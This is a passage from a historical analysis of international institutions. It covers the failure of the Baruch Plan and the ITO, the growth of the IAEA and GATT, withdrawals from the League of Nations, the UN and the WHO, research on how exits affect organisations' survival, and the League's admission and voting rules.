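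Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate control system was working and penalties were in place. The Authority's early tasks would include a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, which meant letting foreigners into the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

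The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had this problem before Baruch's plan did. It also made raw materials the Authority's first job and left the rest of the timetable to negotiation. Its chapter on the transition, also reproduced by Atomic Archive, reassured American readers that bomb plants would remain in the United States throughout the changeover. If the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". A Soviet official could read that sentence as a reason to refuse the plan.

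Some simple arithmetic shows why neither timetable could satisfy both sides. Suppose a completed agreement is worth C to a government and carrying on without one is worth K. If the government gives up its advantage and the other side does not follow, it suffers a loss of L. When it puts the chance that the other side will follow at p, moving first is worth pC − (1 − p)L. This is at least as good as K when

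p ≥ (K + L)/(C + L)

With C = 10, K = 4 and L = 2, the government must see at least a 50 per cent chance that the other side will follow. That threshold rises to 70 per cent if L is 10, and to 85 per cent if L is 30. The American timetable kept L low for the United States, which could keep its bombs until late, and high for the Soviet Union, which had to open its territory early. Gromyko's timetable reversed this, making L high for the United States and low for the Soviet Union.

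Breaking an exchange into small stages normally helps because each side risks less at a time, but this works badly for secrets. A government that closes its bomb factories one by one can reopen them, but it can't undo showing inspectors where its only uranium plants are. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that this information would guide an attack. The Americans also had a secret to protect, since an honest inventory would have shown Stalin how few bombs they had. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, a US war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

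Negotiators eventually worked on the timetable. The United Nations' *Political and Security Questions*, a record of the 1951 debates, describes an American offer to begin disclosure with less secret matters, including raw materials, and work towards the weapons themselves. The American delegate also suggested that an international commission, rather than a political vote, could decide when to move to the next stage, which would have made it harder for the United States to stop halfway. Soviet delegates proposed inspecting all plants that made or stored atomic weapons as soon as a convention was in place, but still wanted an unconditional ban declared first. These were real concessions that might have been worth exploring five years earlier, but by 1951 both countries had the bomb and the United States was fighting in Korea. The Western powers said that no disarmament programme could take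 effect until the fighting there ended.

### Could a better plan have worked?

The formula also shows that no timetable can help if K is larger than C, because p would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. A government in that position prefers its own bomb to any agreement, and it will not join whatever order the negotiators put the steps in.

Stalin probably belonged in this category. He ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and it continued throughout the talks. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A recollection that old is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the Soviet government's actions at the time. Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in 1946 is little evidence to the contrary, because he could endorse inspection in a speech without admitting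 any inspectors.

American leaders were not much more willing. Many thought they needed the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. They find plenty of bad policymaking in Washington, including confusion over who was in charge and a chief negotiator who knew little about the subject, but doubt that fixing it would have led to an agreement. They think an agreement would have required a very different history, such as one in which the Soviet Union accepted a junior place in the world, the two countries were equal in both nuclear and conventional arms, or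 leaders feared an arms race far more than they did. They still find it remarkable that a government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons made the offer at all, and take this as evidence that radical proposals can win official support after a shock, even if the support is shallow.

Their conclusion is persuasive, but they acknowledge that it concerns one episode and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The plan's design was still flawed. Its timetable exposed the weaker side first, which gave Stalin a respectable reason to refuse, and nobody learned whether he would have refused a fairer one.

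### A narrower nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of a speech by President Eisenhower in December 1953. He proposed that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would share it out for power, medicine and farming. He did not ask anyone to give up weapons first. Soviet leaders were sceptical but joined the negotiations, partly because they did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear technology worldwide. The agency's statute came into force on 29 July 1957.

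The IAEA never became much of a fuel bank. Inspection, at first a secondary part of the scheme, took decades to become the agency's most important work.

| Year | What the agency could newly inspect or ask for |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Projects it assisted, and other facilities if the governments concerned asked |
| 1961 | First general inspection rules, for reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat |
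| 1964 | Larger reactors |
| 1966 and 1968 | Plants that reprocess used fuel, then plants that make new fuel |
| 1971 | All nuclear material in states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons |
| 1992 | Its board confirmed that it could demand special inspections of undeclared sites |
| 1997 | Wider information and access in states that accepted an Additional Protocol |

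The early rules covered only the particular plants or materials that a government had agreed to place under inspection, so the government could build other plants that the agency could not inspect. This changed with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to open all their nuclear material to inspection. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 kept them and promised only in general terms to negotiate on disarmament.

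A change in the superpowers' interests made this possible. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that agreement came only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In the formula's terms, the two superpowers no longer had to give up an advantage to gain from a deal, and most of the new obligations fell on other countries.

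The agency gained its later powers after embarrassing discoveries. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it close to sites the agency visited regularly. The agency had been checking what Iraq declared, as its rules required, and the discovery led to the changes of 1992 and 1997. But a right of access achieved little without support. When the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

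The IAEA still cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the Security Council, which decides whether to act (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). An exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Sanctions and a 2015 agreement followed. The agency reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. The agency did its part in those years, but as with the inspectors in Germany in the 1920s, the result depended on what governments did with the information.

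### The trade organisation that Congress never approved

American and British officials developed the idea for the International Trade Organization (ITO) during the war as a companion to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, hoping to prevent a return to the tariff wars of the 1930s. The United States was the plan's main sponsor and the Soviet Union stayed away from the talks, so Soviet resistance had little to do with the ITO's failure.

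Delegates finished the charter of the International Trade Organisation in Havana in March 1948, and 53 governments signed the conference's final act. The Havana Charter's 106 articles covered tariffs and import quotas, but also full employment, economic development, foreign investment, international cartels and agreements to stabilise commodity prices. Each member would have one vote.

The negotiators had added exceptions to bring so many countries in. Countries short of foreign currency could limit imports, for instance, and poorer countries could protect new industries with the organisation's approval. These exceptions, which helped win agreement in Havana, caused trouble in Washington. William Diebold's *The End of the I.T.O.* (1952), an early study of the failure, describes an unlikely alliance between protectionists and "perfectionists". The protectionists feared that the charter would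 let in too many foreign goods. The perfectionists, many of them in business groups that favoured freer trade, thought it would bind the United States while letting everyone else escape its rules. They also disliked the investment provisions, which left host governments largely free to restrict foreign companies.

Truman sent the Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization to Congress in April 1949. A House committee held hearings a year later, but neither chamber ever voted on it, and in December 1950 the administration announced that it would stop asking Congress to approve it. By then the Marshall Plan, the new NATO alliance and the Korean War dominated American foreign policy. Most other signatories had been waiting for the United States to act, and only Liberia had accepted the charter without conditions.

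### A provisional agreement that lasted 47 years

While still drafting the charter, 23 governments negotiated tariff cuts among themselves in Geneva. They did not want to wait for the ITO because details of the cuts might leak, and importers might then hold back orders until the lower rates took effect. American officials also had a deadline, because the law that let the president cut tariffs without a new vote in Congress was due to expire in 1948. In October 1947 the governments put their roughly 45,000 tariff concessions into a General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), together with trade rules taken largely from the draft charter.

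Governments applied the GATT through a short protocol from 1 January 1948. Three features made the protocol easy to accept. Governments had to follow much of the rulebook only as far as their existing laws allowed, so they did not need to repeal anything. They could withdraw at sixty days' notice. And Truman could bring the United States in under the powers he already had. Congress continued to resent the arrangement, and in the 1950s it added a statement to trade laws that they implied neither approval nor disapproval of the GATT.

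The GATT was supposed to be absorbed into the International Trade Organization (ITO). When the ITO failed, the GATT was left without an organisation of its own, and its small Geneva staff formally worked for an interim commission set up to prepare for the ITO. In 1955 members tried to fix this by proposing an Organization for Trade Cooperation that would do little more than administer the existing agreement, but the US Congress did not approve that either.

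Even so, the GATT grew to 128 members by the end of 1994. Its members held eight rounds of negotiations, and average tariffs in the main industrial countries fell from about 20 per cent to below 5 per cent. On 1 January 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over, with a proper charter and a much stronger system for settling disputes. It kept the GATT's rules as part of its own.

The GATT lasted 47 years, but economists disagree about how much it increased trade. Andrew Rose's *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004) found little sign that members traded more than similar non-members. Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei replied in 2007 that the GATT had raised trade considerably for rich countries, which had cut their tariffs, and much less for poor ones, which mostly had not. Enforcement was also weak. An accused country could block a ruling against itself, and members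 authorised retaliation only once, when the Netherlands complained about American limits on dairy imports. Farming and textiles were largely outside the normal rules for decades.

### Ambition, ratification or rivalry?

Over-ambition explains a good deal of the ITO's failure. The tariff rules could win support in Washington, as the GATT showed, but the rest of the charter gave almost every business lobby something to oppose. Over-ambition explains the failure of atomic control less well, because the two sides also rejected each other's less ambitious designs. Gromyko's first proposal, which would have created almost no new institutions, and the Soviet inspection plan of 1947, which would have left plants in national hands, both failed.

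The ITO failed because it could not win domestic ratification. Congress would not approve even the Organization for Trade Cooperation, which was about as modest as an international body can be. The GATT had the advantage of requiring less and not needing congressional approval at all. Its success may even have hurt the ITO, since by 1950 American exporters already had their tariff cuts and little reason to fight for the ITO charter. The Baruch Plan might also have failed at ratification, because a treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, but it never got that far.

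The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union best explains why the plans for atomic energy failed. It made each government value its own weapons highly, distrust the other's promises, and resist any order of steps that would leave it vulnerable first. A less lopsided timetable would have been worth trying, but given the evidence on Stalin, it probably would have failed too.

### Does it follow that governments should start modestly?

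The trade case supports the advice fairly well. Tariff cuts are easy to divide, each round brought benefits without waiting for the next, and a country that cheated did limited damage before others could respond. Delay did little harm, because governments could cut a tariff in 1967 that they had left alone in 1947. But the charter's rules on cartels and commodity prices, which mattered a great deal to poorer countries, never became part of a comparable agreement. The agreement that survived covered the part of the charter that suited the largest traders best.

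The nuclear case is much less encouraging. Baruch and the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted to prevent an arms race between the great powers, but the IAEA has never had the power to limit the weapons of the states that ran it. It has instead worked to stop other countries from building bombs, and has done this imperfectly but usefully.

Meanwhile, the nuclear arms race continued. Zaidi and Dafoe put the combined American and Soviet stockpile at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. All of this happened before the 1971 rules allowed the agency to inspect all of a country's nuclear material.

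It would be unfair to blame the modest start for those years. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, the alternative in 1946 was no agreement, and a small inspection agency would have had little to inspect because there were no nuclear power stations yet. Holding out for the full plan did mean that no international body inspected anything for more than a decade, but an earlier IAEA would not have stopped the American or Soviet programmes. Starting modestly is a sound way to get an institution that lasts. In the nuclear case, however, it did not protect against the danger that had made people want an institution in 1946, because that danger was already present by the time the agency had grown.

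## What happens when a great power stays out or leaves?

The Soviet government refused the plan for atomic control and the American Congress let the trade organisation lapse, so neither body ever opened. The League of Nations opened without the United States, which never joined, and carried on after Japan, Germany and Italy left. Its history is therefore a better guide to how a great power's absence affects a working institution. The reason for the absence matters. Japan, Germany and Italy left over conduct that the League's rules forbade, while other members left because they resented how the League treated them or thought it cost too much.

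### The American refusal to join

President Woodrow Wilson chaired the commission that drafted the Covenant of the League of Nations, but the Covenant was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with a set of reservations by 55 votes to 39, and then without them by 53 to 38. When it voted again on 19 March 1920, the version with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of two-thirds.

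Most senators had voted to join the League in one form or another. The Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, wanted it on record that the United States had no duty to defend other members under Article 10 unless Congress agreed in each case. President Wilson thought this would make the Covenant meaningless and told Democrats to vote against joining on those terms. Enough of them did to block membership. The dispute looks smaller in hindsight, because the League's members gave themselves similar freedom in 1921 to decide whether to impose sanctions.

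Staying out did the United States little harm at first. In August 1921 it signed separate peace treaties that, according to 1914-1918-online, secured the economic rights in the Treaty of Versailles without the security obligations. Later it joined the parts of the League system it liked. UN Geneva's *Chronology* (2022) records that the United States entered the International Labour Organisation in 1934 and that an American became the organisation's director in 1938. But in January 1935 the Senate rejected membership of the Permanent Court of International Justice, which could not enforce its judgments.

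The American absence hurt the League most obviously when American oil kept flowing to Italy. Membership might not have stopped the oil, because under Lodge's terms Congress would have decided whether to restrict exports, and the Congress of 1936 did not want to. But membership would at least have deprived British and French ministers of the excuse that an embargo was pointless while the largest producer stood outside it.

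### The right to leave

Article 1 of the Covenant let any member withdraw after two years' notice, provided it had fulfilled "all its international obligations" by then. Florence Wilson, in *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, traces the clause to President Wilson. The first version bound members for ten years and then let them leave with one year's notice. He agreed to drop the ten-year term and extend the notice to two years. Magliveras (1991), in *The Withdrawal From the League of Nations Revisited*, reads the clause as a sign that the founders wanted a concert of independent states rather than a permanent union.

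The original version would have kept Brazil and Costa Rica in longer but released Japan a year sooner. The ten years would have ended in January 1930, before Japan gave notice in March 1933.

Accounts differ on how far members respected the League's notice rule. According to 1914-1918-online, states left without observing conditions such as the notice period. That is hard to reconcile with UN Geneva's dates, which put the end of Japanese and German membership exactly two years after each gave notice. The League's financial records match those dates. *Membership and Indebtedness in the League of Nations* (1938), a legal note, puts Japan's share of the 1935 budget at 13.97 units, compared with 60 for a full year. That is 85 days' worth and runs to 27 March, the day Japan's notice expired. Japan kept working with the League's technical bodies until November 1938, more than three years after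 its membership ended.

The League did not enforce the other condition, on obligations. Japan still occupied Manchuria when its membership ended, and Germany had announced its rearmament seven months before it left. When the two governments gave notice, the Secretary-General replied to each by quoting the whole clause, including the condition on obligations, and promising to inform the other members. A stricter reply would have achieved little, because insisting that a state was still a member would hardly have punished it.

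Unpaid dues caused more argument. Paraguay's membership lapsed in February 1937, and that August it still owed about 291,000 gold francs. Delegates at the Assembly disagreed over whether a state could leave before paying, and the committee that considered the question avoided a general ruling.

### Why members left

Japan gave notice of its withdrawal from the League of Nations a month after the Assembly condemned its conduct in Manchuria. *Ankündigung des Austritts aus dem Völkerbund durch Japan und das Deutsche Reich* (1934), a note in a German law journal, prints Japan's long telegram. In it, the Japanese government argued that the Covenant should apply differently in different regions, that China was too disordered for the usual rules of international law, and that most members had preferred academic theories to the real work of peace. Germany's letter, sent seven months later, was one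 sentence long and gave no reasons.

Of these governments, only Germany is well described as having left in order to break the rules. It gave notice in October 1933, a week after walking out of the disarmament conference, and rearmed openly afterwards. Japan and Italy left in response to verdicts on conquests they had already made as members. Japan had conquered Manchuria while holding a permanent seat on the Council. Italy had conquered Ethiopia, and gave notice only in December 1937, seventeen months after the League lifted its sanctions.

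Japan's telegram also shows why outsiders cannot easily tell a rule-breaker from a member with a fair complaint. A government that has broken the rules will usually say the body is biased or out of touch. The best evidence is whether the complaint came before the violation.

Other members gave notice of withdrawal over status, money or policy. Brazil and Spain did so in 1926 because, Time reported, they wanted permanent Council seats when Germany was about to get one. Spain changed its mind in 1928, but Brazil left. El Salvador cited "reasons of an economic nature" in 1937, according to Time's *Seventh to Quit*. Chile asked the Council in May 1938 to treat reform of the Covenant as urgent, and gave notice less than three weeks after the Council passed the request to the Assembly.

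Germany had also shown that a walkout could work as a bargaining tactic. It first left the disarmament conference in September 1932. It returned after Britain, France, Italy and the United States joined it in a declaration on equality of rights that December, then left for good ten months later.

### Did departures cause the League's decline?

The League's formal membership peaked after its most damaging losses had begun. It reached 58 in late September 1934, when the Soviet Union, Afghanistan and Ecuador joined within ten days, but that total included Japan and Germany, which had already given notice that they would leave. In April 1939 a British minister told Parliament that 54 states still belonged. He listed six that had left since 1931 and seven more that had given notice (Hansard, 1939).

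The League legally still had 46 members when it was wound up. Modern accounts often say that only 23 remained, a figure that goes back to Magliveras and may count only founding members that had stayed throughout. Some members were lost without withdrawing, such as Austria, which Germany annexed in 1938.

Most departures from the League came after its main failures, which suggests that the departures did not cause those failures. Japan was a member throughout the Manchurian crisis. Of the thirteen withdrawal notices in UN Geneva's chronology, seven came after Italy took Ethiopia's capital in May 1936. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Honduras sent theirs within seven weeks of one another that summer, as the sanctions against Italy were collapsing. Money was a factor for some of these governments, which were behind with their dues, but the League's loss of credibility also made it easier to stop paying.

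The departures then made matters worse. Japan's membership ended in March 1935 and Germany's on 21 October, four weeks before sanctions on Italy took effect, so neither was obliged to join them. Their absence also changed what the remaining members wanted, because Britain and France now had to worry about a hostile Germany that no longer answered to the Council.

Members could also drop their obligations without leaving, which a count of members would not show. In May 1938 the League of Nations Council accepted that Switzerland would take no part in future sanctions.

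White quotes a simpler explanation from the American jurist Charles Fenwick, who thought in 1936 that the League lacked the "corporate unity" to overcome conflicts of interest among the great powers. On this view, those conflicts caused both the League's failures and the departures. This fits Japan, Germany and Italy well, but it fits the United States less well because the Senate voted before the League had much of a record, and the main quarrel was over the terms of joining.

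### The bargain of 1945

The founders of the United Nations wanted above all to keep the great powers in. They gave five of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over all its decisions except procedural ones. A permanent member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it may veto sanctions or military action against itself. It can also block its own expulsion and any amendment to the Charter.

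The League's unanimity rule had given every Council member something like a veto. The Charter took it away from the smaller states and strengthened it for the five largest powers. Under the League's Covenant, a state could not block the Council's report on a serious dispute to which it was a party, because the Covenant did not count the parties' votes. Many smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told them they could defeat it, but they would be tearing up the Charter if they did, and he ripped up his own copy to make the point. In July 1945 the US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

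The Charter also has no clause on withdrawal, which made leaving harder to present as routine. But a committee at the San Francisco conference recorded that the organisation would not force a member to stay if exceptional circumstances led it to withdraw. Only Indonesia has tried to leave. It announced its departure in January 1965, after Malaysia won a seat on the Security Council, and returned the following year. UN officials treated the interval as a pause in co-operation, so Indonesia did not have to apply again.

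None of the Security Council's five permanent members has ever left the United Nations. The Soviet Union came closest in January 1950, when it began boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat. In June the Council passed a resolution recommending military help for South Korea, which a Soviet delegate would have vetoed. The Soviet Union ended its boycott in August. Permanent members can use their veto only if they attend, which gives them a reason to stay that the League of Nations Covenant never gave Japan or Germany.

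The veto prevents the Security Council from acting against any of its five permanent members. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. The League could impose sanctions on Italy, a permanent member of its Council, although the sanctions failed. The UN's founders gave up a power that had not worked against great powers so that those powers would take part. That was probably a good trade for an organisation with many other tasks, but it would be a poor one for a body whose whole purpose was to restrain those powers.

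### An exit that the World Health Organization survived

The World Health Organization (WHO) opened in April 1948. In February 1949 the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia announced that they no longer considered themselves members, and six Soviet allies in eastern Europe followed by August 1950. They complained that the WHO spent too much on administration and did too little to supply countries still recovering from the war. Hostility to the United States, the WHO's largest funder, also played a part.

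The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause either. Officials listed the absent countries as inactive members and allowed them to return. The Soviet Union did so in the second half of the 1950s, after Stalin's death, and the WHO accepted a token payment for the missing years. In 1958 a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union later donated large amounts of vaccine, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

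The WHO's experience suggests that even a very young body can lose a great power and recover. But the United States stayed and kept paying, and most of the WHO's early work in other countries did not need Soviet consent. Eradicating smallpox was different because the virus could return from any country that did not take part, but the Soviet Union had rejoined by the time the WHO took on that task.

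### How often does an exit end an organisation?

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examines 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, and repeats the analysis with data to 2020. Between 1909 and 2014, states announced 334 withdrawals, and 136 of the organisations died. The count of deaths excludes organisations that another one replaced or absorbed.

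They used a Cox model, which compares organisations of the same age and estimates how a given event changes the risk of death:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(bx)

Here h₀(t) is the normal risk at age t, and x is 1 if a member announced its withdrawal in the previous year and 0 otherwise. The model estimates b from the data. The hazard ratio is e^b, so a value of 2 means twice the usual risk of dying in a given year. The model also controls for each body's size, region, subject and breadth of mandate, and for the two world wars.

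*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a 2022 draft covering 1815 to 2014, reported several findings that changed in the published article. People sometimes still quote the draft's results.

| Finding | 2022 draft | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals followed at some point by the body's death | 16% (about one in six) | 13% (about one in eight) |
| One or more members leave | No significant effect | No significant effect |
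| A larger share of members leaves | Risk about three times higher if a third leave | No significant effect |
| A founding member leaves | Not tested | Risk about five times higher |
| A powerful member leaves | Lower risk (regional hegemons) | Lower risk (economically powerful states) |

The result on larger shares probably changed because of two corrections. The article left out two small bodies, including the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance. Three of its members left in 1979, which left fewer than three and so ended the alliance by definition. The article also measured withdrawals in the year before a body's death instead of the same year. Both changes make the model less likely to count withdrawals that were part of a body's final collapse as the cause of it.

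The evidence that an ordinary exit does no harm is weak. The estimated hazard ratio is about 1.6, but the published margin of error runs from 0.4 to 6, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a large one. It is still reassuring that only 7 per cent of organisations' deaths followed any withdrawal, so most had other causes.

The range for founding members is also wide, from about 1.4 to 20, but entirely above 1. Some of these exits were symptoms of an institution's decline. The ending of the Cold War led founding members to leave the Warsaw Pact and also ended the alliance itself. In 1982 the United States and Brazil did not sign a new agreement for the International Tin Council, which tried to keep up the price of tin. Falling demand and sales by non-members did much to weaken the council before it closed in 1990.

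#### Why might a powerful state's exit help?

Some researchers think a great power's departure can push the remaining members to reform or close ranks. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined aluminium ore, closed a few years after losing Australia, which produced 30 per cent of the world's supply.

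These stories are plausible, but the statistical result behind them is fragile. The estimate for b is about −37, which would put the risk at practically zero. A number that extreme normally means that no body in the data died in the year after a powerful member gave notice, so the model could not reliably estimate the effect. Of the 51 organisations that a powerful state left, five died later. That is well below the overall death rate of one in four, but powerful states may belong to sturdier organisations. The results for both founders and powerful states also lose statistical significance when exits are dated from the day they took effect instead of the day they were announced.

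They also found that organisations did better when the departing state returned, which happened in about 40 per cent of all withdrawals. Part of this association must arise because a state can return only to an organisation that still exists.

#### Global powers and young bodies

The study counts a country as "powerful" if its economy was in the top 20 per cent or among the three largest in the organisation concerned, so the group includes South Africa and Indonesia as well as the United States. The draft explains that the study looked at regional powers because there had been too little variation in global ones since 1945 to support a general finding. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011 and later rejoined six. None of the twelve died. But twelve cases from one country are weak evidence of what would happen if another global power left, or if two left at once.

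The two main findings also have opposite implications for a great power that helped found a body. Its exit should raise the risk because it is a founder and lower it because it is powerful. The two features were tested in separate models, so the results do not show which matters more.

The study found no clear trend in the effect of an exit as organisations age. But only about ten of the deaths in its data followed a withdrawal, which is too few to rule out that an exit is more dangerous in an organisation's first few years. The data also leave out great powers that never joined, such as the United States in the case of the League. And an organisation that survives in the data may have lost the ability to do its job, as the League had by 1939.

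### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO. The country had joined in 1948 on the condition that it could leave on a year's notice if it met its financial obligations for that year. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026 with roughly $260 million in dues unpaid. This again raised the question of whether a member can leave without meeting its obligations, which the League had avoided answering in Paraguay's case.

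Because of the withdrawal, the WHO's remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27 in May 2025, about a fifth less than the organisation had first proposed. They also agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent. The WHO has since cut jobs and programmes. Argentina said in February 2025 that it would leave as well, but widespread withdrawals did not follow.

The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Its third departure is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. The American share of UNESCO's budget was 22 per cent until 2011 but had fallen to about 8 per cent by 2025, so the agency has much less to replace this time. UNESCO seems to have responded to the repeated exits by depending less on American money.

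The United States took a much larger step on 7 January 2026, after a year-long review of its memberships. A presidential memorandum ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). They include the UN's climate convention and its scientific panel on climate change, but none set up specifically for AI. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that the 66 no longer served American interests. According to the American Society of International Law, the State Department gave more specific complaints, including duplication and mismanagement, and reviews of other bodies are continuing.

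The United States left fewer than 66 organisations in the usual sense, because the list includes a department of the UN's own secretariat and several offices of special representatives, which have no separate membership to give up. For UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. The list is still much longer than the twelve American exits in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, and earlier cases may be a poor guide to what happens when so many bodies lose the same funder at once.

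The effect of the January 2026 order is hard to isolate. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) pointed out three days later that the administration had already been disengaging from some of these bodies, so comparing budgets before and after the order would understate the damage.

In their 2025 book *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe exit as a damaging way to negotiate changes to an institution. That fits Germany's first walkout in 1932 and the American departure from UNESCO in the 1980s, when the leaving state wanted something the other members could give. It fits the 2026 list less well. If a government objects to a body's basic purpose, as the Trump administration does with much climate work, the remaining members can offer little short of ending the work.

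## Who should be admitted at the start, and with what votes?

Germany entered the League of Nations more than six years after it opened, and Brazil left because of the quarrel over Germany's Council seat. Both events followed from rules on admission and voting that the founders wrote in 1919. Founders have little control over what a great power wants, but they decide who may join at the start and how much each vote counts.

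### Whom the League let in

An annex to the Covenant named 45 original members, of which 32 were to sign the peace treaties on the winning side and 13 were neutral. According to 1914-1918-online, three of the 45, including the United States, never ratified. Any other state needed a two-thirds vote in the Assembly to join. Under the Covenant text published by UN Geneva, it also had to accept any limits the League set on its armed forces and give "effective guarantees of its sincere intention to observe its international obligations", which the original members did not give.

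The annex to the League Covenant left out the defeated countries and Soviet Russia. Austria and Bulgaria had joined by the end of 1920, and Hungary joined in 1922. Germany's delegates had asked for membership at the peace conference, but Germany didn't get in until 1926. France delayed its admission by demanding guarantees that Germany would carry out the Treaty of Versailles. The League also supervised parts of that treaty, such as the new German–Polish border in Upper Silesia, which is probably why German governments saw the League as a tool of the victors.

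In the Soviet case the rejection was mutual. The Allied governments did not recognise the Bolsheviks and had sent troops against them, while Lenin's government regarded the League as an alliance of capitalist powers. When the Soviet Union applied in 1934, the Assembly admitted it by 39 votes to 3. Admission required only a two-thirds majority, so the three opponents could not block it.

In April 1922, when neither country belonged to the League, Germany and Soviet Russia restored relations in the Treaty of Rapallo. Their secret military co-operation developed alongside the treaty. Early membership might not have prevented this, because both governments disliked the postwar settlement, but as outsiders they didn't risk losing a place in the League by working together.

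### Unanimity and its exceptions

Article 5's unanimity rule gave way wherever another provision set a different one, and a good many did.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Procedure, including committees of inquiry | Majority of members present |
| Admitting a new member | Two-thirds of the Assembly |
| Appointing a Secretary-General | The Council, with a majority of the Assembly |
| Creating a Council seat | A unanimous Council, with a majority of the Assembly |
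| A Council report that barred war against a state complying with it | Every Council member except the parties to the dispute |
| An Assembly report with the same force | Every Council member and a majority of the others, except the parties |
| Amending the Covenant | Ratification by every Council member and a majority of the Assembly |

Members also softened the unanimity rule in practice. The Assembly treated states that abstained as absent, and it passed many recommendations by simple majority, so the rule paralysed everyday business less than its reputation suggests. It still applied to the Council's own membership, where it did serious damage.

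The great powers had at first wanted to dominate the Council even more heavily. At the peace conference, the Belgian foreign minister, Paul Hymans, told Lord Robert Cecil, "What you propose is a revival of the Holy Alliance", the pact of conservative monarchies formed in 1815. The smaller states won four elected seats, and the Covenant gave them first to Belgium, Brazil, Greece and Spain.

### The crisis of 1926

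Permanent members had the same vote and veto as elected members, but they also had security and rank because they never had to stand for re-election.

Brazil began to want a permanent seat when its elected one looked unsafe. *Brasil y la Sociedad de Naciones* (Szilágyi, 2024) quotes research that traces the campaign to 1922, when the Assembly recommended limiting elected members to three years. Brazil had already used its vote to protect its rank. In 1921 Chile proposed permanent seats for both Brazil and Spain. When that failed, Britain suggested one for Spain alone, and Brazil blocked it by casting the only vote against it.

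Germany applied in February 1926 on condition that it received a permanent seat on the Council. Spain, Brazil, Poland and China then claimed seats too, according to the National Library of New Zealand's copy of an official report on that year's Assembly. Sweden opposed any new permanent seat except Germany's, and Brazil would not accept Germany's without one for itself. Since either could block the other's solution, the Council could not agree. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *March 1926* records that the talks opened on 8 March and collapsed on 17 March. The collapse also delayed the Locarno agreements on Germany's western borders, which were to take effect only once Germany had joined.

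Szilágyi reports that the other Latin American states, for which Brazil claimed to speak, declined to back its bid. In June Brazil left the Council, losing its veto, and gave notice that it would leave the League. It complained in its note that the League had fallen under European influence and the domination of the great powers (*Why Brazil Seceded* (1926), a newspaper report). This was a fair description of the Council, but the complaint was self-interested, since Brazil had spent years trying to join the dominant group.

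A special committee worked out a compromise over the summer. Germany would get its permanent seat, the elected seats would rise from six to nine, and the Assembly could allow a few elected members to stand again when their terms ended. Poland took one of these renewable seats. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, Spain's delegate said Spain would now ratify an amendment on Council elections so that it could stay on through repeated re-election. Spain still gave notice that it would leave, but only Brazil left. TIME's *The League of Nations Brazil Out* (1928) reported that the Secretariat kept Brazil's final refusal secret for a month.

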